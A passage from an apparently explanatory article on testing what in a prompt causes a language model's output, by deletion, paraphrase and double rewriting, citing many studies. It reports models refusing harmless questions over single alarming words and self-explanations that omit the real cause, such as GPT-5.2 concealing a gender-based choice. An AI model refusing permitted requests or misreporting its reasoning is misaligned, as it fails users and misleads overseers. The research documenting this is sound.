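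Deleting part of a prompt can also fail to reveal a cause if the model learned similar information in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the sentences that best account for an output from the prompt and tests how much the output changes. This change is limited because a model can still produce plausible text from what it learned in training. If a prompt gives facts about a famous person, deleting them may not change the biography the model writes, even if the model had been using them.

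### Asking the model itself

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calls the reply a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. One can check it by making the suggested edit and giving the edited input to the same model in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence the new one.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could record a model's answer to each one and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

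When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on the income task but were usually far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, o3 often made a house expensive by setting its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to the maximum. This is true but uninformative, like telling a refused borrower that she would have got the loan if she were a billionaire. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, only 36% of the suggestions on the income task reversed it. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the suggestions were the smallest possible.

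In a check with Llama 3.3, 91% of the failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question, so chance does not explain the failures.

A later study is more encouraging, though it sets an easier test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answer to a similar case. Other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

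gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

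But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so its choice had depended on gender, which the explanation didn't mention.

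The two results are compatible. A model may be able to describe roughly what it relies on but not predict how large a change would reverse its answer, just as an experienced loan officer might know that income matters but not know the cut-off.

Size seems to help, at least among smaller models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The earlier tests on income, house prices and heart disease found no clear link with general ability, but they involved larger models and required the smallest change that would work, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues only measured how close each edit stayed to the original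 text.

When the models were asked to name the important words before making the edit, their edits became smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. Readers would probably have found these explanations more convincing, although they were less accurate.

Natural wording can mislead in the same way when one model explains another. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite texts to change a separate classifier's output. With simple instructions, it succeeded for 88% of film reviews but only 42% of texts that paired a question with a possible answer. An older method that uses the classifier's internal calculations succeeded for 96% and 99%, respectively, though its texts read less naturally.

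Training may improve self-explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models to predict whether a given change would alter their own behaviour. The training uses experiments that measure how often the behaviour occurs over repeated responses. The paper acknowledges that the prediction isn't useful in itself, since one could run the experiment instead. It also notes that any improvement may come from copying the more capable model that supplied the training examples.

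For now, a model's explanation of its own output is most useful for choosing which parts of the prompt to test by removal. If no single word in a ten-word headline explains the output, the model could suggest three pairs of words to mask. At ten runs per pair, testing those takes 30 runs, while testing all 45 pairs takes 450.

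## When can a paraphrase take the place of a deletion?

A paraphrase can take the place of a deletion when the wording of a passage causes the problem and the writer still needs its meaning. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) collects harmless questions that language models may refuse to answer because of one alarming word, such as "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" Deleting "destroy" would test whether that word causes a refusal, but the remaining text, "How do I my inbox before Monday morning?", omits what the person wants to do. Someone who wants help with their email would do better to replace "destroy" with "clear", which removes the alarming word and keeps the meaning.

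A diagnostic edit may not be the one to keep, even if it leaves the request intact. *Would this change your answer?* describes a language model, Gemma 3, that had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two inputs "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, which shows that the names caused the error. A programmer would probably not want to keep "a" and "b", since they are uninformative. The names "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed the error, and they describe the function better than "max" and "min".

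Unlike a loan applicant, the writer of a prompt doesn't need a causal model, because she sets the input directly and can test the new version before anyone else sees it. But the purpose of the prompt limits what she can change. A newspaper that wants a story about Donald Trump can't leave out his name, even if masking it removes the slant. Deleting "horrible" made GPT-2's dog stories more cheerful, but someone who asked for a horror story has no reason to remove the word. Goethals and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model could write a horrible story about a dog without consistently negative sentiment.

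### Rewording headlines and stories

Goethals and colleagues tried acting on their explanations by paraphrasing. For political leaning, they took the 100 headlines richest in the 20 words their explanations had singled out, asked ChatGPT for a synonym for each word, and had OLMo continue the reworded headlines. The share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8% to 31.4% (*p* < 0.001). The share for random headlines was 38.3%.

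A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment has no control in which other words in the same headlines are replaced with synonyms. ChatGPT's synonyms might make any headline sound less like the work of a partisan newspaper. If the 20 words had accounted for the whole excess, replacing them should have brought the share down to roughly the level of random headlines, but it fell to about 7 points below that level. Rewording may have had an effect of its own, or the gap may be due to chance. If the published spreads are standard errors, which fits the reported *p*-values, the gap has a *p* of about 0.09.

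Some synonyms also preserve more meaning than others. "Legal case" means nearly the same as "lawsuit". ChatGPT replaced "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister", which refers to the same man only while he holds that office. This replacement is also partly a deletion, because it removes a name that may have appeared in many partisan articles in the training data. An editor might accept the replacement in a story about foreign policy but reject it in one about his family.

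The second experiment used the long passages that OLMo tended to continue with negative text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrased either the sentences in the explanations or the same number of sentences chosen at random, with instructions to keep the meaning:

| Prompt | Average negative sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Random sentences paraphrased | 0.31 | 0.37 |
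| Identified sentences paraphrased | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Paraphrasing random sentences produced 0.08 of the 0.11 drop. The remaining 0.03 is very small compared with the spreads, and detecting it reliably with separate groups of prompts would take about 2,000 prompts per group. Comparing the same prompts under both treatments takes fewer, but the advantage of using the explanations is still uncertain.

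In 31.6% of cases, the randomly chosen sentence was also in the explanation, which made the two treatments more alike than they should have been. But this overlap can't account for most of the effect of random paraphrasing. If paraphrasing a sentence in the explanation always lowered the score by 0.11, paraphrasing the other sentences must have lowered it by about 0.07.

Goethals and colleagues point out that conversational models tend to write in a positive tone, so GPT-4o-mini may have made whatever it paraphrased more positive. But *CLEAR* (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments, 46% became clearly more negative and 27% clearly more positive, with an overall tendency towards a neutral tone. For prompts that start out negative, a neutral tone would lower the score too. Goethals and colleagues had also picked their prompts because the output was negative. If the 0.39 comes from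 the runs they used to pick the prompts, rerunning the original prompts would probably have given a lower figure.

Research on robots supplies the kind of control that the headline experiment lacks. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied models that turn camera images and a written command into the movements of a simulated robot arm. One of them turned on a stove every time the command was "switch on the stove", and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui scored thousands of phrasings and had a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". A second language model then reworded commands for new tasks, either under these rules or with only one generic instruction. With Claude doing the rewording, the relative gains they report work out at these success rates:

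| Commands | Original wording | Reworded without the rules | Reworded under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 24.4% | 30.9% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| Written by a model in a natural style | 26.0% | 29.9% | 31.3% |

The rules produced the whole gain for the convoluted commands, a little over half of it for the commands that people wrote, and only about a quarter for the model's natural commands, and that quarter could be due to chance. So knowing which words matter can add to the benefit of rewording, but measuring how much requires a control group. The experiment supports the value of attribution only indirectly, because the rules came from comparing whole phrasings, not from deleting words.

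### Comparing the two edits

Deleting a passage and paraphrasing it answer different questions, and the combination of results can help separate the effect of the wording from that of the content:

| Deleting the passage | Paraphrasing it | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes the output | The wording matters | Use the paraphrase if it serves the purpose |
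| Changes the output | Makes no difference | The content matters | Drop the content if the prompt can do without it; otherwise accept the output or change the system |
| Makes no difference | Changes the output | The new wording has an effect of its own | Find out what the paraphrase added before relying on it |
| Makes no difference | Makes no difference | The passage is irrelevant, or something else is enough to produce the output | Test other passages, combinations of passages and unrelated prompts |

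These readings are inferred from how the edits work, not from an experiment. Goethals and colleagues applied both edits to the sentences in their explanations, but they published only averages for the paraphrases. The averages fit the second row. Sentences counted as an explanation only if masking them brought the score to zero or below, whereas paraphrasing them left it at 0.28 on average. Most of the negativity therefore seems to have come from what the sentences meant, though individual prompts may have behaved differently.

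*Would this change your answer?* gives a possible example of the first row. A user's request for a comedy contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the model wrote a story of psychological decline instead. When "I love being accepted" replaced the phrase, the model wrote a comedy. The replacement may have changed the content as well as the wording, because "hooked on" suggests addiction and "love" doesn't.

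The third row applies when a paraphrasing model adds its own cheerful tone to a sentence that had no effect before. The fourth can be misleading when the output is good. Watts and Cui cite earlier work in which robot models handled paraphrased commands well, but handled nonsensical ones equally well because they were repeating a memorised movement regardless of the command. Anyone who tested only paraphrases would have thought the models understood the commands.

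The table also has exceptions:

- A paraphrase may change the content without anyone noticing. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered how certain, frequent or precise one claim in a scientific text was. AI judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose was new as well.
- Deletion may have changed the output only by breaking the sentence.
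- A failed paraphrase says little about other paraphrases. One robot model succeeded 6% of the time with "turn on the stove" and every time with "fire up the stove". Someone who had tried only an unlucky rewording would have concluded that the task was too hard.
- Some outputs change for no apparent reason. *Would this change your answer?* mentions a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt.

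Using several paraphrases, running each version many times and also paraphrasing unrelated passages would deal with much of this. These steps would not help where the content can't be separated from its wording, as in a quotation or a person's name.

### Paraphrases as explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces*, Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues (2022) gave users paraphrases as explanations instead of deletions. They worked with BabyAI, a simple game world where people type commands to direct an agent among keys, boxes and balls. The program that interprets the commands recognizes the word "ball" but not "circle". If a user types "Go to the blue circle" and the agent does the wrong thing, she demonstrates what she wanted, and the system returns "Go to the blue ball". Deleting "circle" would have made her command even less useful.

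The system finds its reply by solving

minimise *d*(*s*, *s*₀) subject to result(*s*) = *y*₀

where *s*₀ is the user's command, *y*₀ is her goal and *d* measures how far apart two sentences are in meaning. It goes through the sentences that a fixed grammar can produce, up to a certain complexity, keeps those that fit the demonstration, and returns the closest one.

This search has the same form as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed for loans, but it looks for a command instead of an applicant profile. A refused applicant may be unable to reach the nearest profile, whereas anyone can type the suggested command, and the system has already checked that it works. One sentence can therefore serve as both explanation and advice, as researchers studying loan decisions had hoped.

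Tolkachev and colleagues tested the paraphrases on people recruited online. In one study, participants saw a command with three possible explanations and chose the closest in meaning. In another, people saw an explanation after each of 17 tasks, and the researchers measured how many of their own commands the program understood in the last ten:

| Explanation | Chosen as closest in meaning | Commands understood |
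|---|---|---|
| Closest sentence that achieves the goal | 41.4% | 50.8% |
| Closest sentence, ignoring the goal | 34.0% | 49.2% |
| Sentence that achieves the goal, ignoring the user's wording | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| None | – | 10.2% |

Any explanation made people about five times as successful. Fitting the explanation to their goal and wording added only a few points, and the difference between the first two rows of the last column is within the margin of error. Most likely, people learned the program's vocabulary from the examples, and almost any valid sentence would have taught them some of it. In the other study, choosing at random among three options would have given each about 33%, so 41.4% is a modest preference.

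Current language models would have no trouble with "circle", but the stove and the hot plate show that systems that act on language can still depend on particular words. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI agent turns unusual commands, such as "The stove needs to be on now", into ones the robot's control model can follow. This raised one model's success rate from 76% to 90% without retraining. The user doesn't have to learn anything, but she never finds out which wording caused the problem.

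### Rewriting toxic text

Online moderation offers a direct comparison of the two edits, because a moderator can delete offensive words or rewrite the sentence around them. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, used attribution to decide what to rewrite. Their method starts with a classifier that labels texts toxic or non-toxic:

1. Rank the words in a toxic text by how much they contribute to the label, using SHAP or a similar method.
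2. Mask the most important words and let a language model fill the gaps, favouring words that make the text less toxic while keeping it close to the original.
3. Repeat until the label changes.
4. Work out which replacements mattered for the change, and run the search again with only those words as targets.

In one example, the first three steps replaced an obscenity with "hell" but also unnecessarily replaced "you" with "they". The fourth step is meant to avoid such unnecessary changes.

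They compared the method with three others, including CondBERT, which also masks toxic words and fills the gaps but finds the words with a simpler classifier. A separate classifier judged the results, and similarity in meaning came from a language model's numerical representations of the texts:

| Source of texts | Method | Similarity to original | No longer toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions | CondBERT | 66.2% | 98.1% |
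| | Bhan and colleagues | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Offensive posts | CondBERT | 75.6% | 95.9% |
| | Bhan and colleagues | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| Hate speech that is hard to detect | CondBERT | 68.8% | 92.3% |
| | Bhan and colleagues | 86.4% | 82.9% |

Five people who ranked a sample of the rewrites also found CondBERT's the least toxic in two of the three collections. Bhan and colleagues present their method as a different compromise, which is fair. But the similarity scores are somewhat biased in its favor, because they compare each rewrite with the toxic original. Leaving an insult in makes the rewrite more similar, so part of the method's advantage in the third column may come from the same insults that put it at a disadvantage in the fourth.

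Neither method simply deletes words. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) reports on a competition that included deletion as an option. The organisers scored each result by multiplying measures of non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. Deleting every word on a list of toxic terms scored 0.536 on average over nine languages, while Dang and D'Elia's rewriting model scored 0.685. The gap was wider in English, where deletion scored 0.473 and the model scored 0.734.

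In Amharic, deletion scored slightly higher than paraphrasing (0.461 against 0.446). About 30% of the Amharic rewrites that Dang and D'Elia examined were ungrammatical or meaningless, and a sentence with a gap is better than one that makes no sense. Paraphrasing is therefore preferable only in languages where good paraphrases are available.

The competition also included only texts with neutral content alongside explicit obscenities, where rewriting should work best. Even so, some Hebrew rewrites removed legitimate political criticism along with the insults, and a French one merely replaced an obscene insult with "idiots".

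### When rewording is the wrong action

When the content itself is the problem, rewording it more politely doesn't fix it. Suppose a company's prompt tells its chatbot to belittle customers who ask for a refund. Replacing "belittle" with "gently tease" might lower a toxicity score, but the company should delete the instruction. Bhan and colleagues warn that people could use a tool like theirs to disguise hateful posts by finding small changes that get them past the classifier.

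It is hard to say how much hateful text can be reworded honestly. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful posts without the hate, and it rewrote 8,276. It gave no rewrite for the other 3,629, even after a second attempt with a different prompt. The researchers suggest that such texts may be meaningless or beyond saving, but they also found that the model refuses some reasonable requests. The number of rewrites therefore reflects the model's tendency to refuse as well as the posts themselves.

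In other cases, such as the inbox question, the wording is fine and the system needs repair. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Llama 3.1 answered 91.6% of harmless questions as written, 93.0% with an instruction to ignore the alarming word, and 98.7% after a language model rephrased them. SHAP supplied the words to avoid. It matched the words that the researchers had marked as likely triggers 82% of the time, compared with 71% for masking one word at a time. Rephrasing is useful to someone who needs an answer today, but it also made four Llama models between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests, which is a drawback to building it into a product.

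People shouldn't have to learn which harmless words to avoid. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals triggered by harmless words to safety training. Harmful requests in the training data also contain innocent phrases, and models learn to refuse when those phrases appear elsewhere. Only developers can address this, by changing the training.

Attribution that extends to a system's internal parts can help a developer find where to make the repair. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines a robot model that often failed when someone paraphrased its instructions. Replacing a single internal feature raised its success rate from 60% to 96%. The language-processing part of the model had kept the correct task, but the part that controls movement was mishandling it. Rewording the instructions would have hidden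 this fault.

Repairs don't always work, however. One of the models that Watts and Cui studied had already been trained on rephrased commands to make it less sensitive to wording. It still put the eggplant on a sponge 69% of the time when the command said "purple eggplant" and 8% of the time when it said "eggplant". Automatic rewording is a reasonable stopgap in a case like this, provided the developers keep looking for the cause.

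Rewording can also defeat the purpose of a system that uses a text to infer something about its author. Employers have used cover letters this way, because tailoring a letter to the job took effort and suggested a capable applicant. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour market that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became more tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to work histories.

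*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates what happens if written applications reveal nothing about ability. In its simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the paper's economic model, but the direction is plausible. An explanation that told every applicant which phrases to use would have much the same effect as the writing tool.

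An individual applicant may still gain from rewording her letter, especially if everyone else does it. Rewording is easiest to justify when the system penalises something the employer never meant to measure. If a programmer's grammar mistakes in a second language lower a score for programming skill, correcting them makes the score more accurate.

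## How can one check that a rewrite changed only what it was meant to change?

The best check is to compare the rewrite with another text that was rewritten in a similar way but without the intended change. Comparing it with the original isn't enough, because rewriting nearly always alters other things too. These extra alterations are called *off-target changes*. Suppose someone asks a language model to make "The soup was cold" positive, and it returns "The soup arrived steaming hot, and every spoonful was an absolute delight!" The sentiment has changed as requested, but the sentence has also grown from four words to twelve, become gushing, and gained details about steam and spoonfuls.

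Off-target changes can make it hard to tell what caused an output. If a program scores a rewritten sentence higher than the original, the reason could be its sentiment, its length or its detail. Such changes can also undermine a claim that a paraphrase worked. In the sentiment experiment by Goethals and colleagues, paraphrasing random sentences produced most of the improvement.

Telling a model to change nothing else helps only partly. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o that instruction in *RATE* when they asked it to make chatbot replies more positive. One reply had asked the user what "task rabbit" meant, and GPT-4o replaced the question with "Certainly!" and an explanation of what the company Task Rabbit does.

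Other side effects are stylistic. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that made a text more informal, as requested, by writing "totally getting roasted" for "thrust into the limelight". Its filler phrases also lengthened the sentences and changed how hard the text was to read. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), texts that Llama 3 had edited to be more humorous came out as more passive-aggressive than the control texts in every comparison, which a user asking for humour would probably not expect. This is one of the worst results, and it comes from a small, older model.

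### Rewriting a text and rewriting it back

Reber and colleagues study *reward models*, which score the responses of language models and which developers use to train them. They want to know how much a score depends on one attribute of a response, such as positive sentiment. Let *R*(*y*) be the score of response *y*. Let Re(*y*, 1) be a rewrite that has the attribute and Re(*y*, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. There are three ways to estimate the effect:

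- The naive estimate is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't.
- The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with its own rewrite. For a response without the attribute, this is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*y*).
- The double-rewrite estimate rewrites the rewrite back and compares the two rewrites. For a response without the attribute, this is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

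For a response that already has the attribute, the last two become *R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) and *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)). One then averages over all responses.

Suppose a reward model gives positive reviews 7 points and negative ones 5, and deducts 3 points for typos, so the true effect of sentiment is 2 points. Suppose also that the rewriting model corrects typos even when not asked to, as GPT-4o nearly always did.

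| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with typos | 2 | 7 (positive) | 5 (negative) | 5 | 2 |
| Positive, no typos | 7 | 5 (negative) | 7 (positive) | 2 | 2 |

The naive estimate is 7 − 2 = 5, because it includes the whole effect of the typos as well as the effect of sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate averages 3.5, and only the double-rewrite estimate is right. For the Task Rabbit reply, the real scores were 0.077 for the original, 0.108 for the positive rewrite and 0.094 after GPT-4o made that rewrite negative again. The estimated gain from positive sentiment is 0.031 with the single comparison and 0.014 with the double comparison.

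Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive as when it makes one negative. The second is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

*R* = *A*(target attribute, features that rewriting never changes) + *B*(features that rewriting may change)

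Both rewrites then have the same average value of *B*, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. When a single rewrite is compared with the original, their values of *B* may differ and so may not cancel.

Either assumption can fail. The first would fail if, for example, the rewriting model also added an exclamation mark worth 1 point whenever it made a review positive, and removed it whenever it made the review negative. The double-rewrite estimate would then be 3 instead of 2. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. An AI judge rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one, and a second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. These ratings cover the general quality of the rewrites, so they don't prove that the off-target changes differ, but the rewriting evidently works better when adding an attribute than when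 removing one. The second assumption would fail if typos lowered the score of a positive review more than that of a negative one.

The first rewrite can also destroy content that the second can't restore, as happened in an example from Reber and colleagues. The original response summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and the unhelpful rewrite was "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o tried to make this helpful again, it asked for more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful rewrite 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. Comparing the original with the unhelpful rewrite puts the benefit of helpfulness at 0.117, while comparing the two rewrites makes it slightly negative, which is hard to believe. Rewriting back is better suited to attributes that a writer can change without losing information.

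### How well the correction worked

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a question whose answer they knew. They asked whether starting a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They then added typos, but only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it had no effect. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates moved further from it.

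A second test used a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on a review's length. The researchers gradually changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The second rewrite therefore matters most when rewriting fixes something that strongly affects the score.

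When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, the naive method found much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that the models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. The true effects are unknown, so this comparison shows only that the methods disagree. The evidence for the smaller estimates comes from the tests with known answers. Double rewriting is affordable, at roughly $60 to produce both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews.

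The errors cancel only on average, so double rewriting can't show whether a particular paraphrase changed only what was intended. But the same idea could improve experiments on prompts. To test whether "lawsuit" gives stories a political slant, one could have a model paraphrase each headline twice, keeping "lawsuit" in one version and using "legal case" in the other. Both versions would have the paraphraser's tone, so a difference between the resulting stories would be better evidence of the word's effect.

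### Small edits and human edits

Earlier researchers tried to limit off-target change by keeping edits small. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained an editing model for each classifier they wanted to explain, teaching it to fill in masked words to suit a given label. To explain a new classification, the method masks the words that most influence the classifier, has the editor fill the gaps to suit a different label, and searches for the smallest share of masked words that changes the output. On film reviews, it changed the label every time and altered 17.3% of the words on average. Training the editor on randomly chosen gaps instead raised that average to 25.7%. On multiple-choice reading questions, the method changed the answer 91.5% of the time and altered a third of the words.

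Polyjuice, another method from the same period, is more general. McAleese and Keane explain that it is a GPT-2 model trained on sentences paired with altered versions, and that users can request a type of change with a code such as "negation". Polyjuice doesn't need a new editor for each classifier, but its edits aren't guaranteed to change the classifier's output.

Researchers also needed trustworthy edits to test whether explanations were correct, and at first they paid people to write them. *CEBaB* (2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one thing at a time, such as the service from good to bad. The difference between a model's outputs for the original and the edited review serves as the true effect of service on that model. Researchers can then score an explanation method by how close its estimate comes to that difference. Many popular methods did no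 better than a simple baseline that compared the review with an existing one whose other features matched.

### Can language models write the edits?

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the human editors with language models. The prompt told ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold certain others fixed. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" would become a review with a friendly waiter and the same lobster and decor. They used human edits from CEBaB as the standard and tested explanations of five models:

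| Source of the comparison text | Average error, one text | Average error, ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best method of finding a similar existing review | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the other value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits clearly had the lowest error, where 0 is perfect, and averaging over ten texts improved every method. Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, *order-faithfulness*, which requires that an explanation rank one influence above another only if the first has a larger true effect. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, assuming that the average prediction for the edited texts equals the prediction under a true intervention. Off-target changes can make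 that assumption false.

*LIBERTy*, a later study by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), reversed the ranking. To get a standard that didn't depend on human editing, the researchers generated texts from causal models they designed. In their data on job applications, a program first sets an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes, some of which affect others. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, an outline and the background of an invented author. To change the applicant's gender, the researchers change that value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same outline and background.

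By this standard, edits by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method of finding similar existing texts. The edits put two effects in the right order only 49% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 74% for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues argue that language models had done well on CEBaB because they edit the way people do, with the fewest possible changes. If so, agreement with human edits measures a shared editing style as well as the causal effect.

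The criticism of CEBaB is convincing, but the new test is also biased. The matching methods had an advantage because they chose from texts that the same process had generated. The test also measures the total effect of an attribute, so if changing an applicant's gender also changes her work experience in the researchers' causal model, an edit that leaves her experience alone counts as wrong. Gemini was allowed to change such consequences but was not told what they were. In a smaller comparison on the job applications, its average error was slightly lower when it was told to hold everything else fixed (0.54) than when the consequences could vary (0.57).

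Which changes count as off-target depends on the question. Someone testing whether a hiring model responds to the gender stated in an application should keep the work experience fixed, but should let it change when asking how the application would have read if the applicant had been a man all his life. Prompt writers should nearly always keep the rest of the text fixed, because rewording one sentence doesn't affect the others unless the paraphraser alters them.

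### Measuring the quality of a rewrite

Researchers usually judge edits by four measures, each of which misses something important:

| What it measures | Common calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output changes | Share of texts whose label changes | The change may come from an off-target edit |
| Edit size | Words added, deleted or replaced, divided by words in the original | Adding "not" is a small edit that reverses the meaning |
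| Fluency | How well a language model predicts the edited text, compared with the original | A fluent text can contain the wrong facts |
| Preservation of meaning | Similarity of the two texts' numerical representations | Similar texts can differ in a crucial name or number |

The usual formula for the last measure, which *iFlip* (2026) also uses, is

similarity = **e**(*x*) · **e**(*x*′) / ( ‖**e**(*x*)‖ ‖**e**(*x*′)‖ )

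where **e**(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the original text and **e**(*x*′) the list for the edited one. *iFlip* treats this as a measure of how small an edit is, whereas Ross and colleagues count words. The two can disagree completely. A good paraphrase may replace almost every word and keep the meaning, while one extra "not" leaves almost every word in place.

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) lets users choose whether to measure the distance between a text and its rewrite by wording, meaning or grammatical structure. In one example, "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" became "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining". The edit changes one word in seven, reads smoothly and reverses the classification, but the resulting review is rather odd because it praises the animation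 and then dismisses the film.

A rewrite can also be too fluent. Correcting typos makes a text easier to predict, but in an experiment about sentiment this is an off-target change. Ross and colleagues aim for a ratio of 1, meaning the edited text is as predictable as the original.

Some recent work combines several measures. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if it changes the sentiment about the chosen aspect and no other. It also checks separately for contradictions such as "poor and smooth". *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a second model judge each edit, then applies five automatic checks and discards the edits that fail. One check requires the new text to have 75% to 130% as many words as the old. Discarding failures leaves better edits, but these may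 come mostly from texts that were easy to edit, so one should also report how many failed.

The checks have to fit the edit. For example, *VoirDire* (2026) includes an instruction to make reviews more concise while keeping "every fact, number, name and claim". A strict limit on changes in length would reject rewrites that follow this instruction.

### Testing a paraphrase as a remedy

Suppose an explanation has identified two sentences in a prompt as the cause of negative stories, and paraphrasing them seems to help. Five precautions would show whether the explanation deserves the credit and whether the remedy will last:

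1. Paraphrase an equal number of randomly chosen sentences as a control. This catches improvements that come from paraphrasing as such. The random sentences should come from outside the explanation and be of similar length. If the control works just as well, the writer can still use the paraphrase but has no evidence that the explanation picked out the right sentences.

2. Use several paraphrasers, preferably including a person. This catches the habits of a single model, such as a cheerful tone. Taking several versions from one model evens out accidents, as averaging over ten edits did for Gat and colleagues, but it can't remove a habit that all the versions share.

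3. Check the meaning separately from the output. This catches paraphrases that succeed by leaving out what the writer needed to say. Whoever checks should see the original and the paraphrase but not the resulting stories, and should have a list of the facts and requests that must survive. General impressions are unreliable. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8% of rewritten scientific claims to be consistent with the originals, but their agreement with one another was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

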